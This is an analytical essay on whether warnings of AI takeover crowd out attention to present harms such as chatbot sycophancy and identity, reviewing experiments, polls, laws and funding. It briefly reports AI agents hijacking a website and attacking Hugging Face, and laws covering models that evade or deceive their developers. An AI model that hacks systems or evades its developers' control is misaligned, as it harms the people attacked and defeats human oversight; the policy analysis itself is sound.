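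Richards and his co-authors claim that attention to existential risk displaces attention to known harms, but not the reverse. It's hard to see why, since if a legislature has time for only one AI bill, a bill on companion chatbots would also displace a bill on takeover. They may mean that reducing present harms also reduces the risk of extinction, but that depends on the two problems sharing remedies and doesn't follow from attention being limited.

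They also admit that talk of rogue AI could be useful because it gets policymakers and the public interested in AI safety. This matters more than they allow. Let T be the total attention people give to AI and s the share of it that goes to present harms. Present harms then receive

sT.

Suppose that alarm about takeover cuts present harms' share of attention from 60% to 40% but doubles total attention. Present harms then receive 80% of the original total instead of 60%, a third more than before. An advocate who sees only the share could honestly report that takeover is crowding out her subject, and she would be right if the total had hardly changed.

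Some critics object to what talk of takeover makes people assume, not to how much time it takes up. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) warns that people start by supposing artificial general intelligence might arrive, then treat its arrival as inevitable and fit every other policy around it, forgetting that whether to build it is itself a policy choice. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) cites Meredith Whittaker and the scholar Shoshana Zuboff for the view that stories of takeover hide how economic and computing power is already concentrated in a few companies. Counting articles or searches wouldn't detect either effect. AlgorithmWatch's objection applies only to some of those who worry about takeover, though, because people who want to ban superintelligence don't treat its arrival as inevitable.

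### What happened after the 2023 warnings

The first test of whether warnings of takeover draw attention from present harms came in spring 2023, when Hinton left Google and hundreds of researchers and executives signed the statement on extinction risk. Swoboda and colleagues rely on an analysis from later that year of policy, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants, and parallels with environmentalism. The analyst worked in AI governance and admitted to being closer to the people who worry about existential risk.

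Searches for most present harms and for organisations that work on them held steady or rose after the warnings. This doesn't show that the warnings drew no attention away, because interest in AI was rising generally and interest in present harms might have risen faster without the talk of extinction. The analysis therefore also used a statistical model to separate interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally. In the model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright.

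For most of the 14 topics, the estimated effect was too small to distinguish from zero. For "AI ethics", it was a slight fall of about 0.1. Copyright is a poor measure because most people who search for it aren't thinking about AI. The estimates also depend on the assumption that no unmeasured event, such as a television programme about both extinction and biased algorithms, affected searches for both existential risk and the other topics. The author acknowledged that such events probably occurred and called the evidence weak.

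Critics of AI companies, such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, gained Twitter followers faster during and after the warnings. This suggests that the warnings drew attention to present harms rather than away from them, but some new followers may have been interested in the dispute about extinction and learned little about bias or surveillance.

Funding for work on present harms also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant was $570,000 over five years. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so the 2023 grant may partly reflect priorities from before the warnings.

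The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is better evidence for the critics. Of its four round tables on risks, three covered subjects related to existential risk and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international processes could deal better with present harms. That division of labour is sensible if those processes work, but it gave present harms a smaller part of a meeting that many politicians and journalists watched.

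The searches in this analysis covered bias, copyright, autonomous weapons and AI ethics in general, but not identity, attachment to chatbots or loss of judgement. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about whether warnings of takeover distract people from harms to the self.

### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument in three experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to report only favorable results.

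In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to read five headlines and short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT rewrote them in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

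The table shows the effect of reading about existential risk, compared with reading nothing. The researchers tested many hypotheses, so a few differences would probably look significant by chance. The last column shows whether each effect was still significant after correcting for this.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Change | Scale | Survives correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | +0.28 | 1–5 | Yes |
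| | 3 | +0.25 | 1–5 | Yes |
| | 3 | +0.31 | 1–10 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | +0.18 | 1–5 | Yes |
| | 3 | +0.12 | 1–5 | No |
| | 3 | +0.14 | 1–10 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | +0.36 | 1–10 | No |
| | 3 | +0.07 | 1–10 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | −0.42 | 1–10 | Narrowly no |
| | 3 | +0.11 | 1–10 | No |

The headlines made existential harm seem more possible but did not consistently make immediate harm seem less important. If anything, participants rated AI as slightly more capable of immediate harm. In every group of the third experiment, they also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

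Only the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment clearly suggests distraction, and the third experiment didn't reproduce it. Based on the published significance levels, the two estimates appear about equally precise. If so, their average is a fall of roughly 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which is too small to distinguish from zero. So one set of headlines probably doesn't have a large distracting effect, though it may have a small one.

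Participants had a single exposure and answered straight afterwards. Someone who reads about extinction every day for a year might react differently. The results also concern what people say worries them, and a participant can rate both takeover and job losses nine out of ten. The ratings therefore don't show how the risks compete for limited space, such as the top of a newspaper's front page. Rankings would test competition better, and Hoes and Gilardi collected them in the first two experiments, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

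The experiments also didn't include legislators or funders as a group, and ordinary readers' unchanged concern about bias doesn't determine which bill a committee takes up. The article's examples of immediate harm are bias, misinformation, job losses and deepfake pornography. It doesn't mention identity or self-understanding, so it provides no clear evidence on whether talk of takeover affects concern about them.

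### Worry and attention

Psychologists have asked the same question about other dangers. According to Elke Weber's "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one hazard makes them worry less about others. Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues tested this during the COVID-19 pandemic. They found that attention to climate change fell as attention to the pandemic rose, but that people who worried more about COVID-19 didn't worry less about the climate.

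If AI is similar, both sides of the dispute may be partly right. Hoes and Gilardi measured something close to worry, which doesn't seem to be in fixed supply, while Richards and his co-authors are concerned with attention, which apparently is fixed, at least in the short run. A parent may keep worrying about her son's chatbot after newspapers and politicians stop discussing it, but she is then unlikely to get a law that protects him.

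However, climate change and a pandemic are separate subjects, and different experts usually discuss them. Takeover and sycophancy both involve AI, so a journalist who starts with one may well go on to write about the other. Attention to one AI danger could therefore spread to another more easily than attention to a pandemic spreads to climate change.

Warnings of extinction can distract the public only if people pay attention to them, and there is some doubt that they do. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person chose the most and least compelling of four messages, fifteen times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very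 low after the 2023 statement, while searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides connected with chatbots.

The paper suggests that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. It recommends talking about jobs and children to get the public to demand measures against catastrophic risks. This reverses the distraction argument, because people who fear catastrophe plan to use concern about present harms to win political support. Two of the four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which does this kind of campaigning, so the paper isn't a neutral comparison of the dangers.

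Their results are also discouraging for people who want action on harms to the self. Messages about mental health did poorly too, mainly because of one in which a user says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Of the messages the paper quotes, that one is the closest to self-understanding. Concern about relationships was much wider. In the Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries, 60% of people worried about AI's effect on relationships, slightly more than the 57% who worried about jobs. Campaigners might therefore do better talking about a child's friendship with a chatbot than about a distorted self-image.

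The public paid some attention to the 2023 warnings. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reported a rise of ten percentage points in the share of people in Britain who saw AI as a top threat to human survival. But such concern was fairly mild until 2026.

### The alarm of September 2026

Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by 2030 received more than 125 million views. He gave interviews to CNN, the *Wall Street Journal* and *WIRED*, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. The computer scientist Cal Newport described a "tsunami of media attention" in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI can't build superintelligence.

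Most of the public paid attention this time. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69% of the 1,277 Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on 20 September, had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) summarises a mid-September poll for *Politico* in which 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and another 20% saw a significant risk. By the end of the month, 73% told Quinnipiac that they were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

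Concern about AI's everyday effects doesn't seem to have fallen, as it should have if worry about takeover displaced worry about present harms. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, although a three-point change in samples of this size could easily be due to chance.

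Concern about jobs also remained widespread. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that in June, before the alarm, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) still found wide concern in mid-September, but the two surveys asked different questions, so they can't be used to measure a change. Even at the height of the alarm, more people worried about humans misusing AI (52%) than about AI acting on its own (33%), according to Quinnipiac.

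The effect of warnings in September is hard to isolate because people were also reacting to events. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported Coxon's resignation alongside news that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website. A reader who became more worried about AI that day could have been responding to Coxon, the hijacking or both. Stories about misbehaving agents might also keep attention on present harms, which a warning about 2030 wouldn't do.

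Researchers could test whether worry about AI ending humanity displaces concern about present harms by comparing groups whose worry changed by different amounts. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026 the share concerned about this rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals but stayed about the same among conservatives (45% and 44%). If this worry displaces others, liberals' concern about chatbots and children, for example, should have fallen relative to conservatives'. Researchers would have to account for other political changes over those three years.

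All these polls measure opinion, so they can't show whether newspapers published fewer stories about AI companions or biased hiring software in the weeks after Coxon's post. Testing that would require counting articles on each subject before and after the post, ideally both in countries where the story got more coverage and in countries where it got less. The pandemic research suggests that a trade-off is most likely to appear in news coverage, which the polls don't measure.

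A survey that YouGov carried out for Anthropic in late 2025 is the best starting point for measuring concern about harms to the self. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports that among nearly 52,000 Americans, 56% feared that AI would cost people the ability to think for themselves, while 27% feared that a rogue AI would destroy civilisation. The survey predates the alarm, so repeating it would show whether fear of takeover has since grown at the expense of concern about independent thinking, or whether both have grown.

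Public concern may be a poor guide to where the harm is. Only about one in five of the people who feared losing the ability to think for themselves said they would struggle if AI disappeared the next day, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried about it. The people who depend most on AI may therefore not be the ones asking for protection.

### Is the quarrel really about the size of the risks?

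The 2023 analysis argues that people who debate whether takeover warnings are a distraction really disagree about how large the risks are, and should discuss that instead. If everybody agreed that AI had a better than 10% chance of killing everyone within a few decades, nobody would complain about people discussing it, and if everybody agreed that the chance was tiny, it would deserve no time in a policy debate.

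Floridi calls takeover a distraction because he thinks it will never happen. Other people accept the risk but think it already gets enough attention. Two funders could therefore agree on the chance of takeover and still disagree about whether another conference on it would draw journalists away from a more neglected subject.

It works even less well for harms to identity and self-understanding, because neither side has measured how large they are. The same analysis observes that people who worry about takeover constantly struggle to estimate its probability but rarely estimate the scale of other harms, while most of their critics estimate neither. The critics' usual examples are bias, surveillance, misinformation and lost jobs. The two sides could compare rough figures for takeover and for some of these harms, but they have almost no figures for lasting changes in how people see themselves.

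Figures on harms to the self require long studies, and the subject needs attention before anyone will pay for them. A funder who judges these harms to be small because there is little evidence may be partly responsible for the lack of evidence. Takeover could keep attention away from the subject, but so could jobs and bias, which compete for the same journalists and grants. People who fear for their jobs greatly outnumber those who fear a rogue AI. Someone who thinks harms to the self are neglected may therefore find it harder to draw attention from other present harms than from takeover.

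## What lawmakers and funders have done about each concern

If fear of AI takeover displaces concern for identity and self-understanding, this should show in laws and budgets. Since 2025, several governments have made rules on both subjects, often within months of each other, so the rules can be compared.

### California's two laws

In the same week of September 2025, California's legislature passed SB 243, a bill about companion chatbots, and SB 53, a bill about the most powerful AI models. The Assembly passed SB 243 by 59 votes to 1 on 10 September, and the Senate approved the final version by 33 to 3 the next day (LegiScan, *CA SB243*, 2025). The Senate gave final approval to SB 53 by 29 to 8 on 13 September (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Governor Newsom signed both within about a month.

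California's legislature passed both SB 243 and SB 53 in the same year, although Blake Richards and his co-authors had argued in Noema that governments can pass only so many laws a year. Support for the bills also overlapped. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, voted for SB 243 when it first went through the Senate, according to the vote lists in the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025).

The bills had different origins. The office of Senator Padilla, who wrote SB 243, describes the campaign of Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell Setzer killed himself after talking to a chatbot. She testified for the bill at several hearings. The organisations behind SB 53 were Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). Garcia's campaign and these groups' lobbying probably shared few people and little money.

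California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to anyone who offers Californians a companion chatbot, meaning one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over time. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so it may well cover general chatbots that people also confide in. Operators must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might be misled. If they know a user is a minor, they must also take reasonable measures against sexual content and remind the user every three hours to take a break. Users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. These duties began in January 2026, and from July 2027 operators must also report yearly to the state's suicide-prevention office.

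SB 53 covers far fewer companies. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places most duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Since January 2026, these larger developers have had to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

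SB 53 explicitly covers models that evade their developer's control, but it counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It therefore excludes harm that builds up through millions of separate conversations, however large the total, and may also exclude much of the behaviour that worries people about takeover. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 apparently injured nobody, so SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report the attack only if it met a narrower test about models that deceive their developers.

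### What SB 243 leaves out

SB 243 addresses some of the gravest harms chatbots may do, but it does little to protect self-understanding. The woman whose chatbot praised her weak business plan could not sue under it, because the chatbot neither hid that it was a machine nor encouraged self-harm. The law's main protection for adults who aren't suicidal is disclosure, and labeling a chatbot as AI had no detectable effect in the experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues. Disclosure may still help people who think they are talking to a person, but that is a different mistake from believing a chatbot's flattery.

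An earlier version of the bill, from July, included a duty to take reasonable steps against strategies that keep users engaged by manipulating them emotionally, according to the California Legislature's analysis, *SB 243* (2025). The enacted law has no such duty, although the legislature's September analysis, also titled *SB 243* (2025), still identifies emotional manipulation as the problem the bill addresses.

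The analyses don't explain why the duty disappeared, but fear of takeover is an unlikely reason, since legislators could have kept the duty without changing SB 53. More plausible explanations are pressure from companies that profit from engagement and the difficulty of proving manipulation in court. The law on powerful models also became weaker before it was enacted. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 53 as a successor to the stricter SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. If fear of takeover had displaced other concerns, the law on takeover would probably not have been weakened.

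### New York, the European Union and China

New York followed much the same course. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) notes that the state regulated companion chatbots before California did. Since November 2025, operators there have had to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and regularly remind users of any age that they aren't talking to a human. About a month after that law passed, the legislature passed the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Its start date is January 2027, more than a year after the companion rules took effect.

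The European Union addressed both concerns in one law, the AI Act. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and is likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers any person or organisation, large or small, that sells or uses such a system in the EU. It protects autonomy more directly than SB 243 does, but a developer whose chatbot learned from users' ratings to flatter them could argue that nobody intended to manipulate anyone.

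The Act's duties for models with "systemic risk" took effect in August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must test them, reduce the risks they find, secure them and report serious incidents. The accompanying code of practice lists four risks for developers to examine, including loss of control and harmful manipulation. Rules written for catastrophic risks therefore also cover harm to people's judgement, though the code focuses more on the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers than on that of one lonely user.

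China has gone further in regulating AI companions than in addressing takeover. Under the draft of its 2026 rules on human-like AI services, providers were to watch for emotional dependence, intervene when a user is in extreme distress, and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, names loss of human control as a risk but is not legally binding. The draft rules also called for companions to be trained on material that fits official values. Users might therefore become less dependent on their chatbots but still have their opinions shaped by the state, so the gain in autonomy is doubtful.

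### Two cases of narrowing

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on two present concerns, bias and freedom of speech.

The government's stated reasons for the new remit were national security and economic growth, not takeover. The minister responsible spoke of protecting citizens from people who would use AI against them. The institute's researchers continued to study how AI influences users, and several worked on the trial of warm and cold chatbots by Kirk and colleagues, published later that year. The new remit reduced work on bias more than work on the self, perhaps because an AI that can influence people is easy to describe as a security problem.

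The EU has also delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess students, which can affect a person's social identity. The delay leaves the ban on manipulation and the duties for the most powerful models in force. One group of present harms therefore has to wait while the rules on catastrophic risk apply, as the distraction argument predicts. But when the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, its reasons concerned competitiveness and paperwork. It said that the technical standards weren't ready and that it wanted to make compliance easier for business.

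### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, a few weeks after Jacob Coxon's warning, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes it as a single page with no legal force. The companies are to monitor their models with internal controls, have a team check that the controls work, bring in an independent auditor, and put a board committee in charge of this process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or agreed testing method.

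None of these commitments mentions effects on users. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an article in the conservative Western Journal that quotes the text at length, reports that the companies will watch for problems "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and for models that hack into other systems. The word "like" leaves the list open. The companies also commit to ensuring that their technology "behaves as intended", which could be stretched to cover a chatbot that flatters people against its developer's wishes, but not one that its developer designed to be hard to leave.

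This accord is the best recent evidence for the distraction argument. A meeting between a president and the leading AI companies is rare, and at this one nobody committed to anything about companions, dependence or children. The timing fits too, since rogue agents had been in the news all summer and the accord mentions hacking. Fear of AI acting against instructions probably influenced which dangers the signatories listed. The accord's title is weaker evidence than it looks, because *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

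But the administration had concentrated on security well before the September alarm. In June, Trump signed an order under which the government can examine advanced models before release. The order concerns national security risks and participation by companies is voluntary, according to Newsday (2026), which also reports that Trump had postponed the signing because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. The consultant Craig McDonogh, cited by PPC Land (2026), attributes the delay to objections from industry, including the investor David Sacks. Under an earlier draft, the government would have requested 90 days of access, but the signed order reduced this to about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) quotes the July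 2025 plan as saying that America is in a race for "global dominance" in AI.

The accord also did little about takeover. MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) reports that the accord sets no consequences for breaches, and quotes law professor Kimberlee Weatherall, who complains that companies can "define what counts as safety". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. People who fear takeover didn't get the binding limits they wanted. A government so reluctant to regulate would probably have done little about chatbots' effects on users even if nobody had mentioned takeover.

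### Where the money goes

The gap is much wider in funding than in law. Coefficient Giving, a large American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for 2025 and gives a projection of more than $1 billion for 2026, about six times the 2024 figure. One reason the funder gives for moving quickly is that it now expects transformative AI to arrive sooner. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on getting AI systems to do what people want.

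The main fund for AI's effects on people is Humanity AI, which ten American foundations announced in October 2025. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the ten, puts the fund at $500 million over five years. The fund's five subjects are democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Identity and users' wellbeing aren't among them, although projects on education or culture could touch on both.

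The first grants from the coalition's shared fund fit this list. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) names recipients of $500,000 each. They include the AI Now Institute, for work on labour, climate and government, and the DAIR Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded. Kinfolk Tech, which uses art and technology to change how communities remember their past, perhaps comes closest to working on identity. None of the stated purposes concerns how chatbots affect users' understanding of themselves, so funding for present harms can't be assumed to cover this one. Other present harms seem to have received funding that might have gone to harms to self-understanding, and takeover scenarios played no part.

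The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, addresses both concerns in one programme. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists the programme's four areas as biological threats, cybersecurity, human control of AI models, and AI's impact on young people, including their development and human connection. The foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants but hadn't published how much each area would get. Fortune (2026) reports that the foundation's wider $1 billion pledge also covers AI's effects on mental health, especially children's.

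OpenAI itself has paid for research on its users. Its *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million, and *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) committed another $5 million to independent studies of people aged 13 to 17. The *EMEA Youth & Wellbeing Grant* (2026) added €500,000 for organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Resolution's single grant is about twenty times the size of these three programmes combined.

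Two more programmes are easy to misclassify. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertises $10–30 million from Coefficient Giving for work on AI and human health and wellbeing, with a focus on poorer countries. The OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) offers $50 million to nonprofits that use AI to serve their communities, but this money is not for research on how AI affects people.

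| Funder | Sum | When | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168 million | 2024 | AI safety, security and building up the field |
| | $351 million | 2025 | The same |
| | Over $1 billion expected | 2026 | The same |
| | $10–30 million | 2026 | AI's effects on health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries |
| MacArthur Foundation and nine others (Humanity AI) | $500 million | Five years from 2025 | Democracy, education, culture, work and security |
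| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million, nearly final | 2026 | Biological threats, cybersecurity, control of models, young people |
| | $50 million | 2026 | Community nonprofits |
| OpenAI | $5 million | September 2026 | Research on teenagers |
| | Up to $2 million | December 2025 | Research on mental health |
| | €500,000 | January 2026 | Youth safety and wellbeing |

The rows in this table can't reliably be added up or used to compare spending on the two concerns, because some figures are pledges over several years and others are a single round of grants. "AI safety" also includes work with little direct connection to takeover, and research on making models follow people's wishes might also make them less sycophantic. The table leaves out what AI companies pay their own staff to work on wellbeing or safety, as well as ordinary government grants to psychologists. Only the research on teenagers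 and mental health, the youth grants and an unknown part of the $130 million are plainly about effects on users, and even these mostly concern health and development rather than identity.

Increased funding for work on AI takeover doesn't seem to have shrunk other budgets. Coefficient Giving says it is also giving significantly more to global health and farm animal welfare this year, and Humanity AI began while AI safety funding was doubling. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants fit Scott Alexander's guess about where such funders would otherwise put their money.

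The two fields also have different shortages. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its work and that there are more promising safety projects than people to work on them. OpenAI received more than 1,000 applications for its $2 million in mental health grants, so funding them all would have left less than $2,000 for each. OpenAI calls the applications high-quality, though it has an interest in saying so. If even a tenth of them were good, research on users was short of money while takeover research was short of people. That is a reason to give the next dollar to research on users, though the two fields may still compete for gifted researchers.

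Another drawback of company money is that OpenAI is choosing who studies the effects of its own product, since its mental health grants come from its business, not its foundation (OpenAI, 2025). Spending also does not guarantee a safe product. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media tested OpenAI's service for teenagers and found that it failed in five key areas, a month after OpenAI announced the $5 million for research on the same age group.

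### Would the self have got more without the fear of takeover?

California, New York and the EU acted on takeover alongside chatbots or manipulation. When governments narrowed their attention or weakened a rule, the known reasons were mostly security, competition with other countries and resistance from industry. This counts against the claim that institutions can deal with only one of the two concerns at a time, though they might still have done more about harms to the self if nobody had talked about takeover.

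We can't tell from the votes and dates what the California legislature would have done in September 2025 without SB 53. Legislators might have had time to rewrite the duty on emotional manipulation instead of dropping it. Or, without years of alarm about powerful AI, fewer of them might have cared about AI at all, and SB 243 might have been even weaker.

These cases are also a biased sample. Places that passed both kinds of law are easy to compare, but if fear of takeover stopped a legislature from drafting a bill on companion chatbots, there is no bill to find. Official reasons have a similar gap, since a minister will say that a policy serves security or growth but is unlikely to say that a headline about extinction drew her attention away from chatbots.

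The American states could provide a better test. Researchers could record when each state first debated a bill on powerful models, then see whether its bills on companion chatbots became rarer or weaker compared with those in states that hadn't yet had such a debate. Legislators interested in AI may well propose both kinds of bill, so simply counting bills would tend to hide any displacement. Following the same committees before and after the debate began would help reveal it.

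Such a study might still miss the harms that matter most to Floridi and Vallor. Even where takeover was hardly on the agenda, lawmakers who regulated chatbots mostly addressed suicide, sexual content and the protection of minors. Those harms have identifiable victims and families who can testify, while people who have slowly stopped trusting their own judgement are unlikely to appear before a committee.

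## How to weigh a present harm against an uncertain catastrophe

A committee that wanted to protect people's judgement would still have to decide how much that protection is worth compared with a lower risk of catastrophe. Two imaginary programmes, with illustrative figures, show what the decision depends on.

Programme A lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive by one in a million. This saves 8,200 lives on average, though the programme will almost certainly save nobody. Programme B costs the same and redesigns a technology with one billion users. The technology seriously harms 0.1% of them, or one million people, and the redesign spares a tenth of these, or 100,000.

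Let w be how much sparing one person this harm counts for, as a fraction of saving a life. Programme B does more good if

100,000w > 8,200,

which means that w has to be more than 0.082. For someone with forty years left to live, 0.082 of a life is a little over three years. So B is better only if the harm is about as bad for its victim as dying three years early. But if A lowers the risk by only one in 100 million, the threshold falls to 0.00082, which is about twelve days.

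Many harms to the self probably fall between these two thresholds. Suppose a flattering chatbot keeps a man estranged from his sister for five years, which makes those years a tenth worse. He has lost the equivalent of half a year, or 0.0125 of a life. If all the harms are like his, B does about fifteen times as much good as A when A's effect is one in 100 million, but less than a sixth as much when it is one in a million.

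The ranking therefore depends on how far A lowers the risk and how bad each harm is, and nobody knows either number well. Agreeing on the probability of takeover wouldn't settle how far A lowers it. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, A has to remove one part in 100,000 of it, and if the chance is 1%, one part in 10,000. Forecasters try to estimate the chance of catastrophe, but they rarely estimate how much of it a given programme would remove. The 0.1% in programme B is also a guess, since the chatbot companies' figures don't show how many users would have been better off without the chatbot.

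### Splitting a budget

A large funder can usually pay for some work on both present harms and AI takeover. The first dollars in a field tend to do the most good because they go to the best projects, and because later projects partly repeat what earlier ones have achieved. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* illustrates the second reason with made-up figures for engineered diseases. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a disease infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer laboratory research would halve the first chance, and a system that detects new diseases in wastewater would halve the second. Whichever measure comes first would remove half a percentage point of risk, and the other would remove only a quarter of a point.

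A simple formula shows what diminishing returns do to a budget. Let x be the share that goes to work on takeover, and suppose the good that the whole budget does is

a·ln(x) + b·ln(1 − x),

where a and b are the weights the funder gives to work on takeover and on the self. Another dollar does equal good in either use when a/x = b/(1 − x), so the best share is

x = a/(a + b).

Someone who gives AI takeover four times as much weight as present harms to identity and self-understanding should therefore spend 80% of the budget on takeover and 20% on those harms. Even someone who gives takeover a hundred times as much weight should leave about 1% for them.

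This is the best split of all the money in both fields, and the actual split may already be far from it because of what other funders have given. Suppose takeover research has $900 million, research on the self has $100 million, and a new funder with $50 million thinks 80/20 is right. Of the new total of $1,050 million, $840 million should go to takeover research. Takeover research already has more than that, so the funder should spend the whole $50 million on research on the self.

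This result depends partly on the logarithm, which makes the first dollar in an empty field enormously valuable. If that dollar were worth less, the best split could give one field nothing. Some projects also do little good until they reach a certain size. A trial of chatbots with fifty participants might detect nothing, so it can be better to pay for one large trial than to divide the money between a small trial and a small safety project. A $100 donation is too small to change what the next dollar achieves in either field, so the donor may as well give it all to the field where it does more good.

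### Counting people who don't exist yet

Programme A looks very different if people who might live in the future count too. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) note that humanity has more than 200,000 years left if it lasts only as long as a typical mammal species, and that the Earth could stay habitable for another billion years. They defend strong longtermism, the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future.

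The dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* uses an estimate from the literature of about ten quadrillion future people, which assumes an average of one billion people on Earth until it becomes uninhabitable. A one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of extinction would then save ten billion lives on average. To match that, each harm that programme B prevents would have to be as bad as 100,000 deaths, so we can tell that B would lose without knowing much about chatbots.

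*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that calculations like this greatly overstate the value of reducing existential risk. One mistake is confusing the risk in one period with the risk over the whole future. A programme that gets humanity through this century doesn't protect it in the next one. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-million chance of lasting another billion years, the risk of extinction would have to average no more than about 1.4 in a million per century over those ten million centuries.

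A second mistake is to ignore background risk, the risk from all the dangers that the programme doesn't address. If the risk of extinction is r in every century, then humanity can expect, after surviving this one, to last on average another

(1 − r)/r

centuries. At 20% per century this is only four. With ten billion new lives a century, surviving this century would then be worth 40 billion future lives, far fewer than ten quadrillion. The third mistake is to neglect how populations change, for example by assuming that people will fill all the room available. Birth rates could fall and leave a long future with few people in it.

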